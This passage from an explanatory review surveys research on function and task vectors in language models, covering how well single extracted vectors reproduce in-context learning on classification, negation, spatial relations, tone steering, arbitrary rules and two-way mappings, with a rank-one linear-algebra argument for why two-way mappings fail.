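The study has other limits. It tested only one model, and Da Silva and colleagues found large differences between models even on the simplest tasks. Language models wrote the examples and another language model graded the answers, so a correct answer could get a lower score if the expected answer was wrong. Each vector also came from a single prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged over 100, so some of the failures could be due to noise.

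### How well do vectors classify texts?

Standard benchmarks avoid the problems with generated data and AI judges, because people have already agreed on the labels. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) tested eight text-classification benchmarks, with 30 demonstrations and five runs for each. They compared only the model's probabilities for the possible labels, so the model couldn't lose points for answering in the wrong format. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in percent.

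| Benchmark | What the model decides | Zero-shot | Function vector | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Topic of a news story | 75.0 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| DBPedia | Category of an encyclopedia entry | 69.0 | 69.4 | 83.2 | 97.7 |
| HateSpeech18 | Hate speech or not | 60.6 | 63.0 | 67.6 | 74.3 |
| MR | Positive or negative film review | 82.2 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 94.5 |
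| SST-2 | Positive or negative sentence | 86.8 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 94.2 |
| SST-5 | Sentiment on a five-step scale | 25.6 | 26.2 | 34.8 | 48.3 |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentence | 59.2 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 86.0 |
| TREC | Kind of answer a question calls for | 49.4 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 79.1 |
| Average | | 63.5 | 66.8 | 70.8 | 82.7 |

Recovery is 81% for the function vector and 86% for the task vector, but the zero-shot accuracy of 63.5% accounts for most of that. Demonstrations raise accuracy by about 19 points, while the function vector raises it by about 3 (17% of the demonstrations' benefit) and the task vector by about 7 (38%). Kwon and colleagues also tried two other ways of extracting vectors, which gave averages of 66.4% and 70.4%.

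The function vector's one clear success, on TREC, isn't repeated on Llama 2 13B, where the vector adds less than half a point. On film-review sentiment, the task vector adds almost nothing to Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy but raises Llama 2 13B's from 61.2% to 83.2%, compared with 94.4% with demonstrations. The subjectivity benchmark is the only one where neither vector works on either model. On Llama 2 13B, accuracy stays at about 50% with either vector but rises to 82.3% with demonstrations, so the model can learn this distinction from examples even though neither vector transfers it.

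Kwon and colleagues got better results by letting the vector depend on the query. They ran 256 unlabelled texts with and without the demonstrations, and fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts how the demonstrations change the final hidden state. For a new text with zero-shot state $h$, they add the vector $Wh$. This raised the average to 75.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 79.5% on Llama 2 13B. Each text gets its own vector, so these aren't compact vectors in the sense used here. The improvement suggests that the demonstrations' contribution varies from text to text, although fitting the matrix also uses much more data than extracting one vector.

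### Can a vector carry an understanding of negation?

Todd and colleagues found that vectors can select an item from a list. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tried a more demanding kind of selection, using sentences from real reviews that contain "not", "no" or "n't". One task is to find the negation word, and the other is to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

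Yanaka and Yamamoto tried four answer formats, since a model might understand scope but struggle with a particular format. The model had to copy out the words in the scope, bracket them in the full sentence, give only the last word of the scope, or mark every token with a 0 or a 1. With ten demonstrations, neither GPT-J nor the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 got any sentence right in the 0-and-1 format, so Yanaka and Yamamoto dropped it from the vector tests. They tested both kinds of vector on queries that the model answers correctly with demonstrations.

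With the vectors, accuracy at identifying the negation word was about 90% on GPT-J and 80% on Qwen3, but accuracy at identifying its scope ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the format and the vector. Task vectors did better than function vectors, especially in later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest this is because a task vector replaces what the model has already computed at the token where it is inserted.

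The success on negation words may be less impressive than it looks, because there are only three possible answers and a vector that just made "not" more likely could do well. A simple heuristic gets 64.7% of all the sentences right, slightly more than either model with demonstrations (62.0% and 64.3%). If the models rely on a similar shortcut, the filter would keep mostly the sentences where that shortcut works.

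Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the vectors may fail on scope because the models find it hard to recognize that the task is to extract several tokens, or because they don't grasp scope well from examples. The last-word format casts doubt on the first reason, because its answer is a single word and the vectors still had little effect. But even with demonstrations, GPT-J gets only 24.5% of these queries right and Qwen3 only 32.6%, so there may be little task representation to extract.

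### Do vectors work for relations between objects in pictures?

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Spatial Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that process both images and text. Each demonstration is a picture with two object names, such as a cup and the object above it. The model must infer the relation from four demonstrations and then name the right object in a new picture. Fu and colleagues built a function vector for each relation from its ten most influential attention heads. They tested OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, each with about four billion weights.

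Each of their artificial images shows a central object, one object each above, below, left and right of it, and a sixth further away. On images with objects absent from the training data, Qwen3-VL named the right object 23.3% of the time with the function vector and 21.3% with four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo scored 11% and 9.4%. The vector does slightly better than the demonstrations in both models, but guessing at random among the other five objects would be right 20% of the time. Neither model had learned much from the demonstrations, so it means little that the vector recovers their accuracy.

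Fu and colleagues then trained the function vector on 1,000 examples, without changing the model's weights. The trained vector raised Qwen3-VL to 72.2% on the new objects, and OpenFlamingo to 13.6%. Qwen3-VL can therefore use spatial relations, and a single vector can trigger that ability even where demonstrations don't. But the training added information to the vector, so the result is only weak evidence of what the model itself represents during in-context learning.

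The vectors can also be combined. "Above left" wasn't among the trained relations, so it was represented by a weighted mix of the vectors for the four basic relations. The weights were set using one example picture, according to how strongly each vector led the model to the right object. With these mixed vectors, Qwen3-VL reached 45.1% on diagonal relations, compared with 28.7% with four demonstrations, and OpenFlamingo reached 16.8%, compared with 8.1%. In real photographs, vectors from the artificial images worked about as well for OpenFlamingo as vectors made from the photographs.

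### Can function vectors change the tone of a text?

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, for example to make it more polite. They usually build it from pairs of texts that differ in the trait they want to change. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared function vectors with one type of steering vector, the in-context vector, which they added at every layer and token.

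Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on word tasks such as antonyms and capitals. For capitalization on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 28.8% without a vector, 66.5% with the in-context vector and 97.1% with the function vector. In-context vectors did better on two tasks that change a text's tone, which were removing toxic language and turning a negative review into a positive text. A classifier judged each output.

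| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove toxic language | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Turn negative into positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

The function vector made both results worse. Its score on toxic language had a standard deviation of 33 points across runs, so the average is very uncertain.

The in-context vectors scored high but made the text much more repetitive. On Pythia, one such vector made the output repeat a meaningless phrase about the law, which a toxicity classifier would rate as harmless. Brumley and colleagues discarded the most repetitive outputs before scoring. Building the vectors differently gave more fluent text but a somewhat weaker change in tone.

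They also tuned the strength of the in-context vectors but not the function vectors, because stronger or weaker function vectors produced incoherent text. Moving the function vector to the middle layers improved its results on tone by about 10% when it was applied at one layer and by up to 21% at two layers. So some of the failure comes from using the usual layer, a third of the way up the model.

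Brumley and colleagues' main explanation is that tone, unlike word tasks, isn't controlled by a few attention heads. The 20 most influential heads had little effect on the tone tasks, and function vectors did badly on tasks where this effect was small. However, each head's score measures how much it raises the probability of one expected answer. A rude sentence can be made polite in many ways, and a head that changes the tone may not make any particular version more likely, so the procedure could miss heads that matter.

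Other work also suggests that changing sentiment is hard. Nadaf asked models to rewrite sentences with the opposite sentiment, and on Llama 3.1 8B his vectors averaged under 10% accuracy. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven shifted the behaviour in the intended direction on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. The vectors were more effective when the examples used to build them changed the model's activations in similar directions. If a behaviour has no consistent direction, neither method can find a single vector for it.

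### What share of ordinary tasks does one vector serve?

None of these studies directly measured the share of tasks that a single vector can serve. Tikhonov and colleagues say only that task vectors work well on a small subset of their tasks, but their average mark allows a rough upper limit. If serving a task means averaging at least 8 out of 10 for correctness, an overall average below 3 would mean that vectors serve fewer than 38% of the tasks, even if all the others scored zero. If the others averaged 1, the limit would be 29%. The model could do some of the tasks within that limit without a vector. However, a threshold of 8 is strict for tasks on which the model scores lower than that even when given demonstrations. The estimate applies to one eight-billion-parameter model and one way of extracting vectors.

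It is clearer which kinds of task a single vector can capture than what share of tasks it can capture. A single vector does best when one choice settles the whole answer, such as which language to write in, and the model can already carry out that choice. It does worst when the answer needs a separate decision for each item. Vectors also failed to transfer two tasks with short answers, labeling a sentence as subjective or objective and finding the last word of a negation's scope. No single word reliably shows whether a sentence is subjective or where a negation's scope ends, whereas "World Cup" is almost enough to identify the topic as sports.

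## Can one vector carry a new rule that takes several examples to define?

A model learns what labels such as "sports" and "subjective" mean during training, but it has to infer a made-up rule from the demonstrations. Suppose each demonstration is a string of letters followed by 1 or 0, where 1 means the string has more than five characters. Ordinary text doesn't connect the digit 1 with long strings, and no single demonstration is enough to identify the rule.

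Researchers use the word "categorization" for learning a new rule from examples and for two much easier tasks. One is picking the only animal in a list, where function vectors work well. The other is giving a news story a familiar label such as "sports", where the results were mixed. The evidence that a model may form no single vector comes from arbitrary rules like the one about string length, so success with animals and fruit doesn't contradict it.

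### How does a model learn a made-up rule?

One study compared arbitrary rules with familiar tasks on LLaMA 7B. With a single country-capital pair in the prompt, the model named another country's capital about 70% of the time. On the string-length rule, it needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80% accuracy, even though the rule had only two possible answers. The study also tested rules about the size of digits and the position of points on a plane.

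To see why the rule takes so many demonstrations, suppose the model has already learned that the answer is 1 for strings with more than $k$ characters and only has to find $k$.

| Demonstration | Length | Values of $k$ still possible |
|---|---|---|
| qwertyui → 1 | 8 | 0 to 7 |
| ab → 0 | 2 | 2 to 7 |
| hjklmn → 1 | 6 | 2 to 5 |
| zxcvb → 0 | 5 | 5 |

Four well-chosen strings are enough here, but four random ones usually leave several values possible. The real model also has to infer that length matters, not the first letter or the number of vowels. Accuracy therefore rises gradually. A twelve-character query is easy after two demonstrations, while a five-character query stays uncertain much longer.

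To test for a task vector, the group averaged the model's hidden state over many prompts for the same rule and inserted the average into a new run. On simple strings, accuracy was 0.78 with demonstrations and 0.61 with the averaged vector, so the vector recovered 78% of the accuracy. But if guessing scores 0.50, demonstrations improve on chance by 0.28 and the vector by only 0.11, about 39% as much.

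The researchers then looked at the answers inside the demonstrations. In "qwertyui → 1", the token "1" is the first place where the model has access to both the string and its label, so the hidden state there can combine them. When the researchers transplanted the states from all these answer positions instead of one averaged vector, accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.66, which closes less than a third of the gap to 0.78. Some of the information the model uses must be somewhere else, or in a form that the transplant doesn't preserve.

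A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the information is spread out. The group set the hidden states at the answer positions to zero, a few at a time. On country-capital, accuracy fell only once they had zeroed every answer position, so each one seems to hold enough information to identify the task. On the made-up rule, accuracy fell gradually as they zeroed more positions, as expected if each position held a different piece of the evidence.

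The proposed explanation is that each demonstration produces a separate vector at its answer position. In familiar tasks, these vectors become more alike in the later layers and merge into one task vector, but in the categorization tasks they don't. This fits the results, but the results all come from a single seven-billion-parameter model, and even the simplest vectors work very differently from one model to the next. A stronger model might learn the rule faster and represent it more compactly.

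### How do familiar examples combine?

Methods that build one vector from several demonstrations usually assume that the demonstrations contribute equally. *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024), for instance, processes each demonstration separately, records the model's internal outputs at the demonstration's last token, and averages the results across demonstrations, so their order makes no difference. The paper presents this as an efficient replacement for long prompts and leaves open whether models themselves combine demonstrations this way.

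Wang and colleagues tested that on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. For a prompt with $n$ demonstrations, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only demonstration $i$ and the query. The summed output of the function-vector heads is then that demonstration's own vector, $v_i$. They fitted one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts:

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

where $v$ is the function vector from the full prompt. On Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sums had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vectors, and they explained at least 87.5% of the variance. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sums into zero-shot prompts, they recovered most of the accuracy of the real vectors.

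In a control experiment that took the $v_i$ from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. Most of the agreement therefore comes from something that all prompts for a task share, and less of it from the individual demonstrations. This is unsurprising for a task like naming capitals, because any country-capital pair indicates the same task.

But demonstrations don't always count equally. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which some demonstrations were ambiguous. The pair "let → let" could be an example of the past tense or of copying a word, whereas "make → made" is clearly the past tense. In prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention in the intact model, but only 32%, about their share of the prompt, when the demonstrations couldn't exchange information. So the model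 gives more weight to the clear examples, and it can do this partly because it uses earlier demonstrations when processing later ones.

To see whether this improves the vector, they separately tested how the exchange affects which demonstrations the heads attend to and what information the heads read from them. The change in attention noticeably improved accuracy with the vector in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt, while the change in what the heads read did so in only 56.

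Wang and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified transformer with one attention head that decides between two tasks. If the model does better than chance and minimizes their loss function, every clear example of a task produces the same vector. The model also attends less to ambiguous examples than to clear ones when a prompt contains both. The theorem assumes that some inputs distinguish the two tasks by themselves, so we can conclude little from it about a rule that only a combination of examples can reveal.

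### Do the two findings conflict?

These results mostly concern different tasks. Wang and colleagues' five ordinary tasks are naming capitals, athletes' sports, the countries parks are in, past tenses and French translations. Even in the ambiguous versions, a few clear demonstrations are enough to identify the task. With the string-length rule, every demonstration is ambiguous on its own, and it takes a set of them to narrow down the cut-off.

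It's tempting to conclude that adding vectors works when each example identifies the task and fails when the examples have to be combined. But addition can also combine partial evidence. If a model considers a fixed list of possible rules $z$, and the examples are independent once the rule is given, probability theory gives

$$\log P(z \mid D) = \log P(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, z) + \text{constant}$$

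where $D$ is the set of demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$. Each demonstration adds its own term, so a vector with one number for each candidate rule could collect the evidence simply by summing. The model would need a place in its hidden state for "more than four characters", another for "more than five characters", and so on. It probably has such a place for "past tense" and "French", which it met constantly in training. For a made-up combination of a property, a cut-off and two labels, it may not.

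There is another possibility, which is that the model never works out the rule. It could compare the query with the demonstrations and copy the labels of the most similar ones. Theoretical work that Wang and colleagues discuss often models in-context learning like this. In the simplest version, with numerical inputs and labels, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top x_{n+1} = \Big(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} x_{n+1}$$

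where $\eta$ is a constant and $x_{n+1}$ is the query. The expression in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so even this comparison could fit into one vector. But the attention in real transformers is not linear, and the sum generally can't be rearranged in this way. The model would then need the individual demonstrations when it reads the query, and one vector extracted beforehand would lose information.

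Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads in language models favour demonstrations that reveal the task over those that resemble the query. This is evidence against the comparison account for familiar tasks, but it doesn't show whether the account holds for arbitrary rules. Applying their decomposition to the string-length rule would help decide between the two explanations. If the individual vectors added up to the full vector, but the full vector still failed when transplanted, the problem would be what the vector contains, not how the model combines the examples.

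### When does a small transformer form a task vector?

Pretrained models see too much training data for anyone to know exactly which rules it contains, so some researchers train small transformers on artificial tasks instead. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks such as $y = w^\top x$, where $x$ is a list of six numbers and the hidden weights $w$ define the task. Each prompt uses new weights, and one example isn't enough to determine them.

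Yang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on 76.8 million prompts, then copied the hidden state at a demonstrated answer into a prompt with only the query. The mean squared error was about 0.25, somewhat higher than with the demonstrations, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. So one vector can carry much of a rule that takes several examples to define, and the need for several examples can't be the whole reason the vector failed on LLaMA 7B.

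However, the result depended on details of the set-up that have nothing to do with the rule:

- **Format.** A task vector formed only when each answer directly followed its input. With an extra token between them, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, Yang and colleagues found no sign of one. They suspect that pretrained models use the arrow because it has a meaning in ordinary text, whereas for a new model it is just a placeholder.
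- **Depth.** Models of moderate depth had the clearest task vectors. In deeper ones, the information was spread over several layers, perhaps because these models can solve the regression in one pass without storing the weights anywhere.
- **Number of examples.** The vector was clearest just before additional examples stopped helping. For some settings this was at about the fourth example, and afterwards the task information became more dispersed.

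The effect of depth matters most for interpreting failures. With eight layers and ordinary training, accuracy with the transplant was close to random on all three tasks, although the model could do them from demonstrations. The other two tasks were a regression with a sine function and a discrete task in which the model had to infer $a$ and $b$ from the examples and then compute $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$.

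Yang and colleagues then changed the training so that the model was rewarded for having a usable vector. For each prompt, they minimized

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}};\, \tau_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the error, $M$ is the model and $f$ is the hidden rule. The first term is the usual training objective, in which the model answers the next input given the prompt $P_i$. In the second term, it has to answer a separate query using only the vector $\tau_i$, which comes from a chosen layer at the $i$-th demonstration. With this objective, the transplant did almost as well as the demonstrations, provided the chosen layer was in the middle of the model or later. In-context learning itself was about as good as before. These rules do fit into one vector, then, and ordinary training just gave the eight-layer model no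 reason to put them there.

Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before it, give a similar positive result. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer that has to infer from a sequence how likely each state is to follow each other state. Replacing an attention layer's output with one recorded on a different sequence made the model apply that sequence's probabilities to the current state. One vector therefore carried a whole table of probabilities, though in a model trained only to learn such tables.

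Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied how such vectors arise during training. Each of their regression tasks had 16 inputs, only four of which affected the output, and there were four possible sets of relevant inputs. A model that knows the right set needs about four examples to find the weights, while one that doesn't may need up to 16. During training, the hidden states for one set separated from the others first, and the model's error on that set fell at the same time. The other three sets separated later, also as the error fell.

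At the end of training, overwriting a hidden state with the average for the correct set improved the predictions, and using the average for a wrong set made them much worse. The vector identifies which of four familiar sets applies, but the exact weights still come from the demonstrations in the prompt. A single vector may therefore be enough to choose between known kinds of rule even when the rest of the rule has to stay in the prompt.

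Han and colleagues also found a case where in-context learning worked well without separate vectors forming. They trained a model on several types of regression, including ordinary linear regression and a variant in which negative values are scaled down. The hidden states for the different types overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one by one affected the types similarly, which suggests that the model solved them with the same method and so did not need a separate vector for each.

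### Does familiarity from training predict success?

Results from the small models suggest that a vector should work when the model has learned to recognize a task as one of a known set. Han and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with two groups of six tasks. Within each group, the inputs look the same and only the hidden rule differs. In one group, the model must give the first word of a certain part of speech in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other, it must combine two binary numbers using a logical operator. For 10110 and 11010, AND gives 10010, OR gives 11110 and XOR gives 01100. Prompts with random answers served as a control.

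They measured how well the hidden states separate the tasks. For each prompt, they took the state just before the answer, found its ten nearest neighbours among the states from other prompts, and checked whether most came from the same task. The states for AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed clear clusters. Those for XOR, its opposite XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with the states from random-answer prompts, so they may not have encoded any rule.

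This separation also predicted how much a vector would help. Inserting the average state from a task's correctly answered prompts raised accuracy by up to about 14% for the well-separated tasks and by only about 2% for the overlapping ones. These prompts still contained four demonstrations, so the experiment measures how much a vector adds to demonstrations, not whether it could replace them.

Han and colleagues conjecture that models better encode tasks they saw often in training, since AND and OR, which were encoded well, are common in ordinary language. Their results only partly support this. NAND and NOR, the negations of AND and OR, were also among the best-encoded operators in Llama 3.1 8B, the larger Llama and three Gemma 2 models, although the words are rare outside computing. Llama 3.1 8B encoded adjectives and prepositions poorly, even though texts about grammar often mention them.

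Difficulty might also explain the results for the operators. XOR and XNOR may be harder for the model to compute, and therefore harder to recognize in the examples, because they treat a pair of digits with exactly one 1 differently from pairs with none or two. AND, OR, NAND and NOR depend only on whether the number of 1s reaches a cut-off. Han and colleagues didn't measure how often each task occurs in the training data, so their experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of frequency.

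*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) provides a more direct test, using 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as antonyms and French translation, and a variant of each with an unnatural change to the input word or the answer. In 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, the hidden states for the ordinary tasks moved towards the matching task vector as the number of demonstrations grew. The hidden states for the altered tasks stayed almost at right angles to the space that the familiar task vectors span. The pattern held across model families, though Gemma 3 4B was an exception.

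This is the best evidence that familiarity matters, because the altered tasks keep much of the original content. But it shows only that the models don't represent the altered tasks as a mixture of familiar ones. An altered task could still have its own vector, in a direction that no familiar task uses, and testing this would require a transplant.

Some rules work with arbitrary words, so "familiar" has to describe the rule and not the words. In an ABA sequence, the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested whether these two rules could be transferred to a prompt containing only the first two items. Without demonstrations, the model followed ABA 1% of the time and ABB 8%. After the researchers copied in the outputs of 16 of its 208 attention heads from a ten-example prompt, it followed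 them 56% and 73% of the time. The same two items led to different answers depending on which rule the copied outputs came from.

That experiment replaced the outputs of 16 heads separately, so it doesn't test a compact vector. The ten-example prompt also ended in the same two items, so the copied outputs could include information about that query. Copying only the outputs of the nine heads that retrieve the answer raised ABA accuracy to just 18%, so the other seven contribute more than a ready-made answer. One example is enough to tell ABA from ABB, which makes these rules easier to identify than a cut-off for string length.

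If familiarity matters, training a model on a task should improve its internal representation of that task. Han and colleagues tested this by retraining either the first or the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried a more informative prompt without retraining. The separation score is the share of prompts whose task can be correctly identified from their nearest neighbours.

| Condition | Parts of speech: separation | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary numbers: separation | Binary numbers: accuracy |
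|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers retrained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers retrained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Retraining the early layers helped most, which supports the idea that the model is often limited by its ability to recognize the task. But a vector that identifies the right task is of little use if the later layers can't carry it out. With the better prompt, the model's hidden states identified the part of speech almost perfectly, yet accuracy rose by only nine points. Retraining the last layers more than doubled accuracy on binary numbers without making the tasks any easier to tell apart.

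## Why do single vectors fail on mappings that run in both directions?

A single vector can also fail on a task that combines familiar ones. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the right answer is "d", because every demonstration switches the case of its letter. On LLaMA 7B, task vectors work well for converting letters to upper case and equally well for converting them to lower case. To switch the case, the model has to choose between these two conversions based on the query.

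This is a two-way mapping, which the literature calls a bijection task. It joins a one-to-one mapping from a set $\mathcal{X}$ to a set $\mathcal{Y}$, here from lower-case to upper-case letters, with its inverse, so a query can come from either set. Translating words between English and French in both directions is another example. Every query still has exactly one right answer, unlike in a prompt that mixes demonstrations of two different tasks for the same inputs.

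*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, from a group at Ohio State University, proposes a theory of what a task vector is. The theory implies that task vectors should fail on two-way mappings, and in the paper's tests they mostly did. The failure is clear, at least for letter case, but it is much less clear whether the theory explains it.

### How could a vector act like a demonstration?

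The main claim of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* is that a transplanted task vector works like a single demonstration distilled from all those in the original prompt. The 2026 version calls this the "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" conjecture. An earlier version called it the Linear Combination Conjecture and, more specifically, described the vector as a weighted sum of the demonstrations' hidden states. For the prompt "hot → cold, fast → slow, tall → short", the vector would be like one extra pair whose input mixes "hot", "fast" and "tall" and whose answer mixes "cold", "slow" and "short".

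The group derived this in a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. In each prompt, a hidden matrix $W$ turns inputs into answers, $y_i = Wx_i$, and the model has to answer a new input $x_{n+1}$. An earlier formula for this kind of model had single numbers as answers. Here the answers are vectors, so the model's summary of the demonstrations becomes a matrix:

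$$\hat y = W' x_{n+1}, \qquad W' = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

Each product $y_i x_i^\top$ is a table of every number in $y_i$ multiplied by every number in $x_i$. Their sum $W'$ is the model's estimate of the hidden matrix.

In the group's prompts, each demonstration consists of an input, a blank token that stands for the arrow, and an answer. They proved that, under some restrictions on the weights, training can come to rest at a solution in which the first layer does two jobs. It joins each input with its answer, and it writes a blend of all the demonstrations into the state of each arrow:

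$$x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i y_i$$

Up to constant factors, one half of the arrow's state holds the blended input and the other half holds the blended answer. A real demonstration has the same layout after the first layer. The group trained small models, which learned weights of this form.

When a researcher inserts that state into a zero-shot prompt, it is the only demonstration, so the estimate reduces to one product, $W' = \eta\, y_{\text{tv}} x_{\text{tv}}^\top$.

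These blends don't make the small model more accurate, since it does equally well on prompts without arrows. The group showed that the blends can help if training randomly deletes tokens, because they then serve as backup copies of the demonstrations. The group suggests that other disturbances make the blends useful in full-sized models.

They also looked for the same steps in a pretrained language model by measuring how much each attention link affected the model's error. In one layer, each answer token drew mainly on its own pair. Two layers later, the last arrow drew on all the answers, and the task vector worked best when inserted one layer after that. This order fits the conjecture. But under almost any account of task vectors, the last arrow would collect information from the demonstrations, so the order doesn't show that the task vector behaves like a demonstration.

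### Why can't one demonstration go both ways?

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can cover. A matrix that leaves every vector in three-dimensional space unchanged has rank three. A product of two vectors, $ab^\top$, has rank one, because for any input $x$

$$ab^\top x = (b \cdot x)\,a$$

and $b \cdot x$ is just a number. The input can change the output's length and sign, but the output always lies along $a$. With a single demonstration, the model's estimate $W'$ has this form, and every answer is a multiple of $y_{\text{tv}}$.

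Now suppose that a rank-one matrix $W = ab^\top$ sends a non-zero vector $x$ to $y$ and also sends $y$ back to $x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are outputs of $W$, so both are multiples of $a$. On any multiple of $a$, the matrix $W$ only multiplies by the number $c = b \cdot a$. Therefore

$$y = Wx = cx, \qquad x = Wy = cy = c^2x$$

so $c^2 = 1$ and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. Both cases can occur, because the matrix $xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ sends $x$ to itself and its negative sends $x$ to $-x$. A rank-one matrix can copy a vector or flip its sign, but it can't swap two vectors that differ in any other way.

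As an example, let (1, 0) stand for "a" and (0, 1) for "A". With the two demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a" in the prompt, and $\eta = 1$, the model's estimate is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank two and swaps the letters correctly. If a task vector blends the two demonstrations first, with weights of ¾ and ¼, the blended input is (¾, ¼), the blended answer is (¼, ¾), and the estimate is

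$$\begin{pmatrix}1/4\\3/4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3/4&1/4\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\9&3\end{pmatrix}$$

This gives (3, 9)/16 for "a" and (1, 3)/16 for "A". Both are mostly "A", which is right for the first query and wrong for the second. If the two weights are equal, the output is an even mixture of "a" and "A" for both queries. Either way, the model can't do better than 50% accuracy.

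### What happened on LLaMA 7B?

The group extracted each task vector from prompts with ten demonstrations. The table shows the vector's accuracy in each direction separately, then the results on the two-way task.

| Mapping | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Two-way, demonstrations | Two-way, vector | Two-way recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 55% |
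| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 65% |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 67% |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 67% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 51% |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 63% |
| Present and past participle | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 60% |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 67% |
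| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 | 88% |

Letter case gives the clearest result. The model is always right with demonstrations, and the vector is nearly always right in either direction alone, but the vector scores only 0.55 when the task includes both directions. The group reports that the model gives the right letter in the wrong case.

All the recovery figures are above one half, so none of these tasks would count as a failure by Li and colleagues' limit, but that limit is far too lenient here. A vector that only worked in one direction would already be right on about half the queries, if they come equally from both sides. We can estimate such a vector's score by halving the better of the two one-way scores, which gives 0.50 for letter case, 0.42 for French and 0.48 for the past tense. The two-way vector beats this estimate by five to eight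 points on letter case, Italian and plurals. On the other five pairs it does worse, by as much as 15 points for the past tense. So there is little sign that the vector carries both directions on any of the eight pairs.

On some two-way mappings, even the demonstrations hardly work. With ten demonstrations, LLaMA 7B scores 0.98 on present to past and 0.99 on past to present, but 0.52 when the two are mixed, about what it would get by always working in one direction. The mixed tasks for French and the past participle score only a little higher, at 0.54 and 0.55. The model has mostly failed to learn these tasks from the prompt, so we can't conclude much from the vector's failure on them. The evidence against the vector comes mainly from letter case, the "-ing" form and plurals, with weaker support from Italian and Spanish.

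The problem also appears in LLaMA 13B and Pythia 12B. On LLaMA 13B, the vector averages 50.7% on the two-way tasks, compared with 69–86% on the four other task categories. On Pythia 12B, it averages 42.3%, compared with 62–85%. These scores come from whichever layer worked best, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to be the cause.

### Does the rank of the mapping explain the failure?

Taken literally, the linear model predicts failure even on one-way tasks where task vectors succeed. The example above had only one letter in two cases. With all 26 letters, a rank-one matrix couldn't do even the one-way task, because "a", "b" and "c" would all produce multiples of the same vector. For the same reason, it couldn't map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. More layers wouldn't help, because the linear model builds its answer entirely from the demonstrated answers, and the transplant provides only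 one.

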